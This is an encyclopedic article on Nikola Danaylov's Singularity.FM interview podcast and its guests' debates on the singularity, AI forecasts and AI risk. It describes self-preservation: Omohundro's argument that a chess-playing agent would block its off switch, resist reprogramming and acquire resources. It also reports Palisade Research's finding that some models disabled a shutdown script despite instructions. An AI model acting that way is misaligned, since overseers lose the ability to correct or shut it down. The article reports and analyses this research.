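# Singularity.FM: Nikola Danaylov's interview podcast on AI and the future

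## How the podcast began, 2006 to 2011

Singularity.FM is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence and the future of humanity. Nikola Danaylov, a Bulgarian-born writer and speaker who lives in Toronto, has hosted it since 2010, first as Singularity Podcast and then as Singularity 1 on 1. All three names refer to the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. In most episodes, Danaylov talks with one guest for about an hour. Guests have included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Danaylov's numbered list had reached 333 episodes by August 2026. He is the source for most of the show's history and nearly all its audience figures.

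### Two books and 300 résumés

Danaylov grew up in communist Bulgaria and moved to Canada in 1998. He studied political science, philosophy and economics at the University of Toronto and then took a master's degree in political science at York University, also in Toronto, according to *Nikola Danaylov, M.A.*, a profile on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival.

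In 2006 Danaylov read two books that, as he put it in *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (2026), blew his mind. One was Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which argues that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. The other was *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross about many of the same ideas. Danaylov regards them as in a sense the same book, but says that Stross's story changed his life and Kurzweil's graphs did not.

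His thesis at York, *Hacking Destiny: Critical Security at the Intersection of Human and Machine Intelligence*, was about drone warfare. Danaylov argued that people should pay attention to machines choosing whether a human being lives or dies, rather than to the "clash of civilisations" that many then saw in the wars of the period. The degree did not get him a job. He sent out 300 résumés, got one interview, failed it, and started a blog called Singularity Weblog. In *Charlie Stross* (2011), he said *Accelerando* was at least partly responsible for both the blog and the podcast.

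Danaylov's podcast began in 2010, although the Singularity Weblog "About" page dates his interviewing to 2009. The first guest was James Harvey, who had written *Singularia*, a book on the singularity. The second, on 30 June 2010, was Michael Anissimov, media director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Anissimov called the singularity the biggest challenge facing humanity. Danaylov's notes in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (2010) are mostly an apology. He wrote that he had a long way to go before he would be any good at interviewing, and that luckily his guest was eloquent enough for both of them.

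### Three meanings of one word

Guests on the show often disagreed because they meant different things by "singularity". Danaylov collected these meanings in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), along with a classification that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made in 2007.

Kurzweil represents the accelerating change school, which holds that the pace of technology follows a curve. In this view, the singularity is a future period when change is so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. Anyone who trusts the curve can extend it to predict when future changes will happen.

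The mathematician I. J. Good originated the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that if a machine could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, it could also design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument requires only that someone build the first such machine, not that progress follow a smooth curve.

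The third school, the event horizon, centres on unpredictability. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "technological singularity" in 1983, compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into. He told Reason that events beyond it are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

Yudkowsky argued that these ideas conflict. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman minds, the point at which Vinge says prediction fails and Good expects a sudden jump. Danaylov prefers Vinge's version, with Good's self-improving machine as its cause. He concedes that nobody knows what the singularity is or will be, and that people use the word to show their ignorance or to hide it.

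Anissimov wanted to use the term much more narrowly, for a greater-than-human intelligence that speeds up progress, and to leave out life extension, biotechnology and nanotechnology. By that standard, much of the early show was about other subjects. The biologist Aubrey de Grey talked about defeating ageing, and the engineer Kevin Warwick talked about the implants he had put into his own nervous system. Their subject was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, which many listeners associated with the singularity.

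### Socrates and his method

Danaylov hosts the show as "Socrates", a nickname that began as an insult during his time in the Bulgarian army. In *Why I Call Myself Socrates* (2015), he says that he never deliberately chose the name and that it rarely serves him well. He adds that it fits him, because people have always described him as a contrarian and a misfit, and the army sent him to a punishment unit.

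The name also describes the format. In October 2010, in a post now in *singularity podcast*, the archive of his earliest posts, Danaylov wrote that Socrates asks, the guests answer, and listeners make up their own minds. He added that he had opinions but did not think anyone should put much value in them. He let the conversations run long. In the fourth episode, he talked with George Dvorsky, a Canadian transhumanist, for an hour and a quarter, and felt they could easily have gone on for twice as long. In *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1* (2016), he called this an "anti-TED-type" format, in contrast to the short, polished TED talks.

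Danaylov kept his own views out of the interviews and relied on later guests to rebut earlier ones. He deliberately booked critics soon after enthusiasts, but the two sides did not appear together, so neither had to answer the other.

Danaylov has tried to follow the example of Socrates, who took no fees and lived on the generosity of his followers. He has refused advertising, corporate sponsors, a paywall and paid membership, and says he also turned down acquisitions and ideas for television shows. Listeners can donate directly or through Patreon. Funding the podcast this way was a struggle from the start. In January 2012 he did not know how to turn the blog into "an honest and profitable business", according to one of his posts. His first fundraising campaign, that October, missed its $30,000 target. He has described himself as largely unemployable and willing to be broke, and has said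 he cannot tell whether he is more stubborn or more stupid.

The interviews have stayed free, but Danaylov charges for keynote speeches and consulting, which the podcast presumably helps him sell. In the summer of 2026 he also co-taught a course of eight online lectures for 100 euros, although in 2015 he had included teaching fees in a list of fees he would not charge.

### A forecast or a faith?

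The first real dispute on the show began in October 2010. Jason Silva, a television presenter then working on a film called *Turning Into Gods*, believed that humanity would conquer death. Danaylov was fascinated, but the part of the conversation he kept, recorded in *Jason Silva* (2010), was a long credo about dismissing gloom and living creatively. The credo expresses an attitude to the future but gives no reason to expect any particular one. Silva was open about the spiritual side of this, and later told Dazed that religion no longer gives people what it may have given them before the scientific revolution, but that they still want to connect with something transcendent.

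John Horgan, a science journalist and former enthusiast, appeared five days after Silva. Danaylov introduced him as perhaps the best-known critic of Kurzweil. Horgan had already called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision", a rapture for nerds, in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quoted him. He found the yearning for the singularity understandable but thought it distracted engineers and scientists from problems such as poverty, climate change and nuclear proliferation.

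Horgan also had a technical reason, which *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* explains. The article is from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank friendly to transhumanism. Nobody has deciphered the neural code, the system by which brain activity carries thoughts, and Horgan considers this the hardest problem in science. Each mind also appears to be irreducibly individual, so moving one into another medium would be extremely difficult.

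This is a strong objection to uploading a human mind to a computer, which is one of the hopes for immortality. It is a much weaker objection to superhuman AI. Vinge had listed four routes to the singularity: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first two don't require anyone to decode a brain.

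Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, appeared on the podcast in November. In *Kevin Kelly*, Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2010), thought Kelly's new book, *What Technology Wants*, was perhaps the most optimistic defence of technology yet written, but the episode was titled "Technology Doesn't Want A Singularity". Kelly gave one of his reasons in a later interview, Singularity Weblog's *Kevin Kelly on The Inevitable*, where he said he thinks there is no such thing as general-purpose intelligence. If minds are bundles of separate skills, there is no single scale of intelligence for a machine to move up. Good's argument might survive that objection, since its loop needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

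Danaylov interviewed Vinge for over an hour in April 2011 and asked him, among other things, about humanity's chances of surviving the Singularity. Vinge's case reads much more like a forecast than Silva's. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he had argued that if computing keeps improving exponentially for another few decades, the essential result is an intellect that surpasses present-day humans. Vinge (1993) had also predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he said that its arrival would be "very obvious". His prediction can be tested because it has a condition, a deadline and a way to recognise success. By his own definition, however, nobody can forecast what comes afterwards, including the immortality and abundance that drew many people to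 the idea.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote in the *New York Times* opinion piece *The First Church of Robotics* (Lanier, 2010) that computer scientists are as terrified by the human condition as anyone else and want an answer to death. He thought this helped to explain the allure of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution that teaches about fast-moving technologies. In May 2011 he came on the show and argued that the singularity is a religion for geeks. The host, Socrates (2011), disagreed in *Jaron Lanier* and found the reasoning less sound than in Lanier's book *You Are Not a Gadget*, though he allowed that his own poor questions might be to blame.

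Danaylov had a point, because fear of death may explain why people like a prediction but has no bearing on whether it is true. In a later essay for the website Edge, Lanier made a different argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. He argued that translators and others supply the data AI systems run on, while the money goes to whoever owns the computers. He compared telling these contributors that they are "helping the AI" to telling labourers that a pyramid serves a god when it serves an elite. His claim about who profits from the belief could hold whether or not superhuman AI arrives. In the summer of 2011 Danaylov went to Singularity University on a full scholarship and interviewed its co-founder Peter Diamandis.

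Stross, whose novel had helped to start the podcast, was the guest on 1 June 2011, but he doubted its premise. He suggested that the singularity, if it happens at all, may not leave any room for humans. Three weeks later he published an essay, "Three arguments against the singularity". In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, he explained that readers of *Accelerando* kept taking him for a zealot and that he wanted to set the record straight. He could not prove a negative, but he expected no take-off, fast or slow. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted his alternative, a world of increasingly solicitous machines that sense people's needs and respond to them.

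He argued from what people would want to build. An excerpt in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* describes an AI with no sense of self, one that perceives its users' needs as its own. Such a system would not set out to raise its own intelligence for new ends, just as a person's right hand would not go off exploring without them. The argument covers only one design, however, and a single group that chose another would be enough to upset the forecast. Dvorsky, the guest of the fourth episode, replied within two weeks in *Hear that?* (2011). He called the essay "astonishingly unconvincing" and insisted that the early signs of the singularity were becoming obvious, although he said he was not attempting a full rebuttal.

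In January 2011, Danaylov wrote that he deliberately focused on the upside and accepted that there was no guarantee things would turn out well. A year later, he wrote that he did not know whether the singularity would happen.

### Size, reach and the claim to be first

In May 2026, the podcast directory Play Podcasts listed 332 episodes of *Singularity.FM*, about 340 hours of audio, with a median length of one hour. The busiest year was 2013, with 47 episodes.

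Not all of these episodes are interviews. The first 33 appear to be, judging by their titles in the numbered list, Singularity Weblog's *Singularity Podcast*. But twelve of the fifty most recent entries, 284 to 333, are essays, talks and book chapters by Danaylov, including one conversation in which he is the guest. An earlier episode presented a fictional virus outbreak, which he made with the interactive storyteller Trevor Haldenby. Several guests have also returned two or three times. Danaylov says he has interviewed over 300 of the world's brightest minds, but the number of people is therefore probably a little lower.

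Audience figures are harder to check. ArnoldIT's *Singularity 1on1* (2016), a notice asking readers to donate to the show, gave more than four million downloads. The Lifeboat Foundation gives over five million views on iTunes and YouTube. Downloads and views are different measures, and neither source explains how its number was calculated. The newsletter has just over 3,000 subscribers. Danaylov and the foundation say that the BBC, MTV, the *Telegraph*, the *Huffington Post* and other outlets have featured the interviews, but they give no programmes or dates. It is easy to confirm, though, that IEET's *Vernor Vinge, David Brin, Phil Osborn, Mitch Wagner* (2013) opens with the text of his "17 Definitions" article, word for word. The host of TechEmergence (2016), a podcast about AI in business, introduced him as someone who had interviewed more futurists than anyone else the host knew.

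Danaylov calls Singularity.FM the world's first podcast on the singularity, and on his "About" page he extends the claim to artificial intelligence and the future of humanity. The narrower claim may well be right, although there are older recorded interviews on the subject. David Orban, a technology entrepreneur who later became the guest of episode 33, recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he interviewed Vinge about the singularity on 31 March 2008, but this was a single interview. A more serious rival is FastForward Radio, a futurist programme by Phil Bowermaster and Stephen Gordon of the blog The Speculist. Danaylov was their guest in December 2012, but his account of the evening gives no starting date for their show, so it is unclear from that which show came first. The broader claim is much harder to defend, because any earlier podcast on AI or the future of humanity would disprove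 it.

He also goes by "the Larry King of the Singularity", after the American television interviewer. The Lifeboat Foundation credits the phrase to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who was later a guest on the show, but doesn't say where or when he used it. The nickname also appears on Danaylov's "About" page, without attribution.

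## Forecasters, sceptics and the first AI-risk guests, 2012 to 2016

The early guests disagreed about whether the singularity was a prediction or a matter of faith. From 2012, more guests argued about AI itself, often about whether human-level AI was near and whether it would be dangerous. Guests who agreed on one question could disagree on the other. The film-maker James Barrat, for example, came on to warn that AI could end the human era, but he accepted most of Kurzweil's dates.

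### Kurzweil's curves and the brain

Danaylov interviewed Kurzweil in Boston in October 2012. Danaylov wrote in Singularity Weblog's *Ray Kurzweil on How To Create A Mind* (2012) that without *The Singularity Is Near* he would be neither blogging nor podcasting, although he later credited Stross's novel with changing his life. They talked about the Turing test, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *How to Create a Mind*. Kurzweil makes the full case for his predicted dates in his own writing.

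Kurzweil's forecast starts from hardware. He told Edge that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for what they make, so he built mathematical models of technology trends. In these models, the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so underestimating the computing power needed to match the brain by a factor of a thousand would make the forecast only a decade too early. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much by around 2020.

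Kurzweil accepted that hardware without the right software would produce only very fast calculators. He planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, since brain scanners were improving exponentially too. *How to Create a Mind* describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of some 300 million pattern recognisers. The lowest level responds to the strokes of a printed letter, the next to whole letters, and the one above that to words. If one simple unit repeats throughout, engineers have far less to copy than the brain's size suggests. In *Review of Ray Kurzweil's "How to Create a Mind"*, Stolyarov writes that Kurzweil expected computers to emulate human minds by the late 2020s, and finds the account persuasive.

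Kurzweil also bet $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Culpepper's *The Turing Test Trail to Turmoil* (2015), the bet was with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and the winnings would go to charity.

### What the sceptics doubted

In the Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Marvin Minsky called the test "a joke" in a half-hour interview with Danaylov in July 2013. Culpepper quotes Minsky as saying that Turing suggested it as one way to evaluate a machine and never meant it to decide whether a machine was really intelligent. Culpepper added that the test rewards trickery. If they are right, Kurzweil could win his bet even if no one has built the mind he describes.

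Minsky also thought that AI research was slowing down, and 33rd Square's *Marvin Minsky Calls the Turing Test a Joke* (2013) reports that he blamed a lack of jobs for bright young researchers. That is an institutional problem that could change, not a limit on what machines can do. His deeper disagreement with Kurzweil was about method. In an older conversation between them, which Danaylov reposted in *Kurzweil Interviews Minsky* (2014), Minsky said that working upwards from the parts had succeeded in physics but would not explain a computer. The same may be true of a brain, since someone could know what every neuron does and still not know how the brain reasons.

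Noam Chomsky's interview in October 2013 started late, and Danaylov felt rushed and nervous throughout. Chomsky dismissed Watson and the chess computer Deep Blue as little more than public relations. Danaylov quotes him in *Noam Chomsky on AI* (2013) as saying that a program is a theory in a notation that a machine can execute, so people should ask whether it gives insight and understanding, as they would of any theory. Chomsky said that these programs do not, and that we are "eons away" from a theory of being smart.

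He had explained this standard a year earlier to Katz (2012), in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. His example was a computer that analysed a huge number of videos of the view from his office window. It might predict the next movement of the leaves better than any physicist could, but nobody would learn any physics from it.

Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover* reports Chomsky's view that nobody had any grasp of how to get a machine to do anything like the creative activities of a four-year-old. A machine could refute this claim about performance by doing such things. His objection to Watson is a different kind of claim, about explanation, because a program could pass every test anyone set and still teach its makers nothing about how people think.

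In May 2015, Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, and Ronald Cicurel, a mathematician, went further and argued that no digital computer can simulate a brain. Kathleen Miles of *Noema* observed that Nicolelis was a surprising person to call something impossible. He had built the brain-controlled exoskeleton that a paraplegic man used to make the opening kick at the 2014 World Cup, and had linked monkeys' brains so the animals could carry out tasks together.

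In their book, *The Relativistic Brain*, Nicolelis and Cicurel argue that neurons generate electromagnetic fields, which act back on the neurons, and that the result holds information no algorithm can capture. They call this information Gödelian, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But computers do approximate continuous fields, as in weather forecasting, so the two men need to show that the brain contains something even a very good approximation would miss. According to Danaylov's notes in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (2015), they offered 23 scientific predictions that could be used to prove them wrong.

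Their conclusion, like Horgan's point about the neural code, would rule out copying a brain into a computer, but not a machine becoming intelligent in some other way.

### "By default"

Luke Muehlhauser appeared on the show in January 2012 as executive director of the Singularity Institute, where Anissimov had worked. He was a pastor's son from Minnesota who had left religion, and Danaylov thought him one of the clearest speakers the show had hosted. Danaylov's *Luke Muehlhauser* (2012) quotes him as saying that superhuman AI is coming this century and that "by default, it will be disastrous for humanity". Muehlhauser asked listeners to donate or help with problems in mathematics, decision theory and cognitive science.

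Muehlhauser gave his reasons in a paper with Anna Salamon that year. A digital mind could run on faster hardware, copy itself and edit its own code, so it might soon surpass its makers. Most goals that someone could write down leave out things people care about, and a very capable system pursuing such a goal would have no reason to preserve them. Muehlhauser wanted the first superhuman AIs to have human goals. That would require combining the preferences of many people and working out what they would want if they knew more, which nobody knew how to do.

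Barrat came to the same fear through an interview he did in 2000, while making a film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He talked to Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks were casually optimistic, but Clarke thought it was only a matter of time before machines dominated mankind, because "intelligence will win out", as Barrat recounts in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

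Barrat appeared on the show in October 2013, where he compared AI to ballistic missiles rather than video games and called true intelligence an unpredictable "black box". He wanted a science for understanding smarter-than-human machines before anyone built one, according to 33rd Square's *James Barrat on Our Final Invention* (2013), and he worried that American intelligence agencies were probably already pursuing AI for military purposes. Chomsky and Barrat both complained that people build programs they do not understand, but Chomsky concluded that such programs were uninteresting, while Barrat concluded that they were dangerous. In *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (2013), Danaylov called Barrat's book the most thorough answer to *The Singularity Is Near* that he had read.

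### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

Barrat's book drew on the work of Steve Omohundro, a physicist and computer scientist who became a guest in January 2014. On the show, Omohundro discussed rational decision-making and systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe. He made his best-known argument, the "basic AI drives", in a 2008 paper and a conference talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He explained why a system with a harmless goal might do harm without malice or a wish to live.

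Omohundro starts with a rational agent, which has a utility function that gives every outcome a score. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. An example is a robot whose score depends only on how much good chess it plays.

Suppose a robot expects to play 1,000 more good games if it stays on, and none if someone turns it off. Blocking the switch would take the time of ten games. The robot can therefore play 990 games or none, so it blocks the switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this step, while some of his audiences had reacted to the idea with fury.

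The robot has a similar reason to protect its goal. If its owner proposes to reprogram it for draughts, it judges the proposal by its current goal of playing chess, which it would no longer pursue after the change. There are exceptions. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's think tank Self-Aware Systems, suggests that a criminal system might accept law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid being locked up.

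Copies would also help, because several robots may play more chess than one, and keeping them in different places makes the loss of any one less serious. The original would usually still want to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to chess than of the copies'.

Playing better chess also takes computation, which requires hardware and energy. The robot can gain from having more of both, and it has no reason to leave other people's hardware and energy alone unless its score includes their property or welfare. It can also gain from improving its own program. Omohundro concluded that the robot would behave like a human sociopath fixated on chess.

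Almost any other goal that takes resources would lead to the same subgoals. Omohundro also saw them in animals, companies and political groups. He called them economic, meaning that a system can act against them but serves its goal less well by doing so. Designers can also counteract them, for example by giving the system other goals that outweigh them.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of moves and positions its makers defined. The off switch is not in that space, so the program cannot plan around it. The objection holds for Deep Blue, which had no representation of its own plug. But Omohundro's argument assumes a robot that knows someone can turn it off. The force of his argument therefore depends largely on whether people build systems that can reason about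 the world they run in. By 2026 people had built such systems, and developers were giving AI agents access to browsers, email and their own computers.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, appeared on the show in May 2014. He was cheerful about the future if humanity did not "get whacked by the existential risks" first. In the abstract of a talk, *Existential risks and extreme opportunities*, he called AI the least understood of those risks and potentially the deadliest. He later worked with the AI company DeepMind on "interruptibility", according to LCFI's *Stuart Armstrong*. He and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau showed how to prevent some systems that learn from rewards from learning to avoid interruptions that reduce their reward. Their method is meant to help people switch a system off, but it doesn't settle what goals the system should have.

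Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded work on AI risk and helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. KCRW's *Our Final Invention?* reports that he thought he was more likely to die from an AI advance that got out of control than from cancer or heart disease. Danaylov interviewed him in April 2016 and asked him to put numbers on the downsides of AI and of all-out nuclear war.

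### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeoff

Much of this alarm depends on how fast AI would improve. If a machine went from human level to far beyond it within days, its makers might get only one chance to set its goals. Danaylov asked Barrat, Omohundro and Tallinn whether the takeoff would be "hard" (sudden) or "soft" (gradual).

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had argued against the sudden version in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. Many teams improve them a little at a time, and trade with and copy one another, so no single project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's side replies that designing AI is a special skill, because progress in it speeds up progress in all the others. Hanson doubts that any one improvement would have such a large effect.

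Hanson does expect an abrupt change in the economy. His forecast centres on "ems", software copies of human brains that would work far faster and more cheaply than people, with total output doubling every month or so. But the growth would be spread across a whole economy, and it would depend on the brain simulation that Nicolelis and Cicurel think is impossible.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. This is reasonable if the takeoff is slow, but it would be a serious mistake if Muehlhauser is right.

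Hanson's two interviews, in February 2013, ended in a quarrel about ems (brain emulations). Danaylov had read a draft of Hanson's book, which described a world with privatised law, collective punishment and the deletion of ems who could not pay for their storage. He called this "extremist politics in disguise" in *Robin Hanson (part 2)* (2013) and said that no social science could justify it. Danaylov usually kept his views out of the interviews, and he described this one as by far the most vigorous debate on the show up to then.

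In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson answered that he was predicting these outcomes. He suspected that Danaylov, who had presumably accepted plenty of other forecasts, objected to this one because it was cynical. Hanson had the better argument, because a forecast needs evidence that something will happen, and a moral objection to the outcome is not evidence against it. Danaylov could still have asked how anyone could know so much detail about a society that does not exist.

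### After 170 interviews

In June 2015 Danaylov was a guest on the podcast *Review the Future*, whose hosts said he had interviewed 170 experts. According to their synopsis, which he reprinted in *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast* (2015), he found no consensus on the singularity, though opinions did cluster, in a few cases by academic discipline. After five years of the show, he was less convinced than before that the singularity would happen.

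Armstrong had studied the same disagreement. He and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 paper and found that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. More than a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. People who predict human-level AI get almost no feedback on their accuracy, unlike weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether they were right. On this evidence, asking another 170 experts would probably not have helped Danaylov much.

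### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's deadline of 2029 is still three years away, but it looks much less eccentric than it did in 2012. General-purpose AI systems now hold long conversations, write software and prove new mathematical theorems. Kurzweil was too early about the hardware, since a thousand dollars' worth of computing in 2020 was still hundreds of times slower than his figure for the brain. He was also largely wrong to expect the software to come from scanning brains. Today's systems are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. Growth in computing power mattered a great deal, as he said it would, but part of that growth came from companies spending far more on chips, which his price-performance curves leave out.

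The stall Minsky described was already ending. In autumn 2012 a neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies were soon competing for young researchers. Eight episodes after Minsky's, Geordie Rose, a founder of the quantum-computing company D-Wave, contradicted him in an episode titled "Machine Learning is Progressing Faster Than You Think".

Minsky's view of the Turing test has held up better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor sets a harder test, with much longer interviews. As Minsky would have expected, the five-minute result did not end the argument over whether such machines are intelligent.

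Chomsky's claim about four-year-olds has not held up as a claim about performance, since machines now tell stories and answer questions that nobody prepared them for. His claim about explanation has held up better. Danaylov raised Chomsky's doubts with Tallinn a month after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Experts had helped write Deep Blue's rules for judging a position, whereas AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself. That made AlphaGo a more general achievement but, if anything, less of a theory, because what it had learned was stored in millions of numbers that no one could simply read, and language models have many more. Higher test scores will not provide what Chomsky would accept as insight, but researchers who study the models' inner workings may yet find it.

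Events have not shown whether the warnings of disaster were right. Omohundro's argument is the easiest to test on a small scale. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of OpenAI's models disabled the shutdown script, in a few runs even after an explicit instruction to allow it. Omohundro predicted this behaviour, though training that rewards finishing the task might produce it without any reasoning about survival. Hanson had said people would see early, concrete signs of this kind.

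## The book and the AI-safety researchers, 2017 to 2019

For the show's first five years, Danaylov mostly asked questions. In late 2015 he began to argue in public, starting with Singularity University, where he had studied in 2011. A year later he wrote that technology would not save the world, and in January 2017 he published a book of his interviews. In 2018 he returned to AI risk, which he had discussed with Omohundro and Tallinn, and interviewed three of the best-known researchers who worry about it.

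### "Create scarcity to sell abundance"

Danaylov criticised Singularity University at a meetup it had arranged in Rotterdam. In the text he posted that November, *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2015), he said it was neither a university nor about the singularity. Salim Ismail, its founding executive director, often said the same. A Mind Matters profile of Danaylov (2021) calls it unaccredited.

He summed up Singularity University's business model as "create scarcity to sell abundance". Diamandis, the co-founder, had written a book called *Abundance*, about technology making scarce things plentiful. Yet the university would not let its local chapters distribute its hundreds of recorded lectures. Danaylov had heard that some faculty feared nobody would pay for the courses if the videos were free, although MIT and Stanford were already giving many of theirs away. He said the price of an event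 had risen from about $100,000 to as much as $500,000.

Singularity University also aimed to improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. Danaylov said that after seven years it should have reached 125 to 250 million. He presumably assumed that the number would double every year to reach a billion in year ten, which would put it at 125 million in year seven and 250 million in year eight. He said the organisation was nowhere near those figures, but did not say how many people it had reached.

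Some of his charges went too far. He said that Singularity University gave no help at all to people without money, but it had given him a scholarship, and Google had agreed earlier that year to fund free places on the same summer programme. He also guessed that its leaders were preparing to sell it, most likely to Google, but Google never bought it. His complaint about the videos was much stronger, because the organisation could have changed its video policy at little cost.

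About a day and a half after Danaylov published the talk, Rob Nail, the president of Singularity University, phoned him. Nail said some of his points were good and some were bad, without saying which. In a later essay, Danaylov attacked the organisation's slogan, "Be Exponential". He argued that technology amplifies whatever people put into it, and that pollution can grow exponentially too.

### Means and ends

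In 2016 Danaylov ran a crowdfunding campaign for the show, which Singularity Weblog announced under the title "Make or Break". He was still promoting it in September, in an interview he posted as *Technology is Not Enough* (2016). Three weeks later he wrote an essay based on that phrase.

In *Technology is NOT Enough!* (2016), Danaylov wrote that saying science and technology will save the world is almost the same as saying "Jesus will save you!" Five years earlier, he had disagreed with Lanier for making a similar comparison by calling the singularity a religion. He argued that people already had the technology to feed and house everyone, yet 800 million were starving and perhaps 100 million were homeless. He compared civilisation to an alcoholic with a failing liver who hopes that someone will print a new one in time.

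He later condensed the thesis into a motto, "Technology is the How, not the Why or What". In this view, technology provides the means, but people have to get their goals from ethics, which Danaylov has called "the best operating system".

His examples show that having a technology doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. They are weaker evidence that a lack of ethics is the problem. Hardly anyone favours hunger, yet it persists, partly because of war, poverty and governments that cannot or will not act. Working institutions are also a means, and good intentions do not create them. His claim that science and technology have never saved the world was also too sweeping. Vaccination ended smallpox, though only after a long international campaign to deliver it.

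### Twenty people, 21 visions

Danaylov self-published the 502-page *Conversations with the Future: 21 Visions for the 21st Century* (2017) through Amazon's CreateSpace. He said that his listeners had demanded a book, but he did not explain how he had chosen the interviews. In his introduction, *Why the Future adds 0* (2017), he told readers that he had cut and edited the conversations to fit, so the chapters were not transcripts. The full recordings remained online.

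A promotional release on the site of IEET lists only twenty people. Seven are familiar from the show's earlier years: Vinge, Kurzweil, Minsky, Chomsky, Kelly, Rose and Barrat. Ismail is there too, despite the Rotterdam talk. The others are:

- **AI, robots and work:** Hugo de Garis, Suzanne Gildert, Marshall Brain
- **Bodies, minds and death:** Natasha Vita-More, Stuart Hameroff, David Ettinger, Michael Fossel
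- **Physics, economics, money and crime:** Michio Kaku, Jeremy Rifkin, Andreas Antonopoulos, Marc Goodman
- **Science fiction:** Karl Schroeder

The introduction also mentions twenty "visionaries" and invites readers to develop their own vision, so the twenty-first vision may be the reader's. Muehlhauser, Omohundro, Armstrong, Tallinn and Yampolskiy are not in the book, so Barrat makes most of the case about AI risk.

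Danaylov opens with the legend of a king who owes a sage one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard and twice as many for each square after that. He puts a billion grains on the fortieth square, where the true number is about 550 billion, but the mistake only understates his point. He then says the future will "add a 0" to civilisation, bringing ten times more information, ten times faster. This is a figure of speech, since he doesn't measure anything. He advises readers to slow down, decide what future they want and work backwards to a plan. He kept "singularity" out of the title because he thought any single idea about the future works like coloured glasses.

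The people in the book do not all agree. Kurzweil, for example, treats the neuron as the brain's basic unit of computation and estimates that the whole brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, argues that tiny protein tubes inside each neuron also compute, at up to 10^16 operations per second per neuron. With about 100 billion neurons, the brain would then perform up to 10^27 operations per second, or 100 billion times Kurzweil's figure. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, a difference that large would delay Kurzweil's hardware forecast by about 37 years.

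Hameroff's other claim is a more serious challenge to Kurzweil. He and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that consciousness depends on quantum effects in these tubes, so an ordinary computer would not be conscious at any speed. The physicist Max Tegmark, a later guest on the show, calculated in 2000 that such effects would vanish in less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues replied that the effects could last up to a ten-thousandth of a second, which is still shorter than a neuron takes to fire. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who first appeared on the show between Russell's episode in September 2018 and Rees's in early 2019, holds a view closer to Kurzweil's. He regards the mind as a kind of software, and told Danaylov that we need to understand AI to understand who we are.

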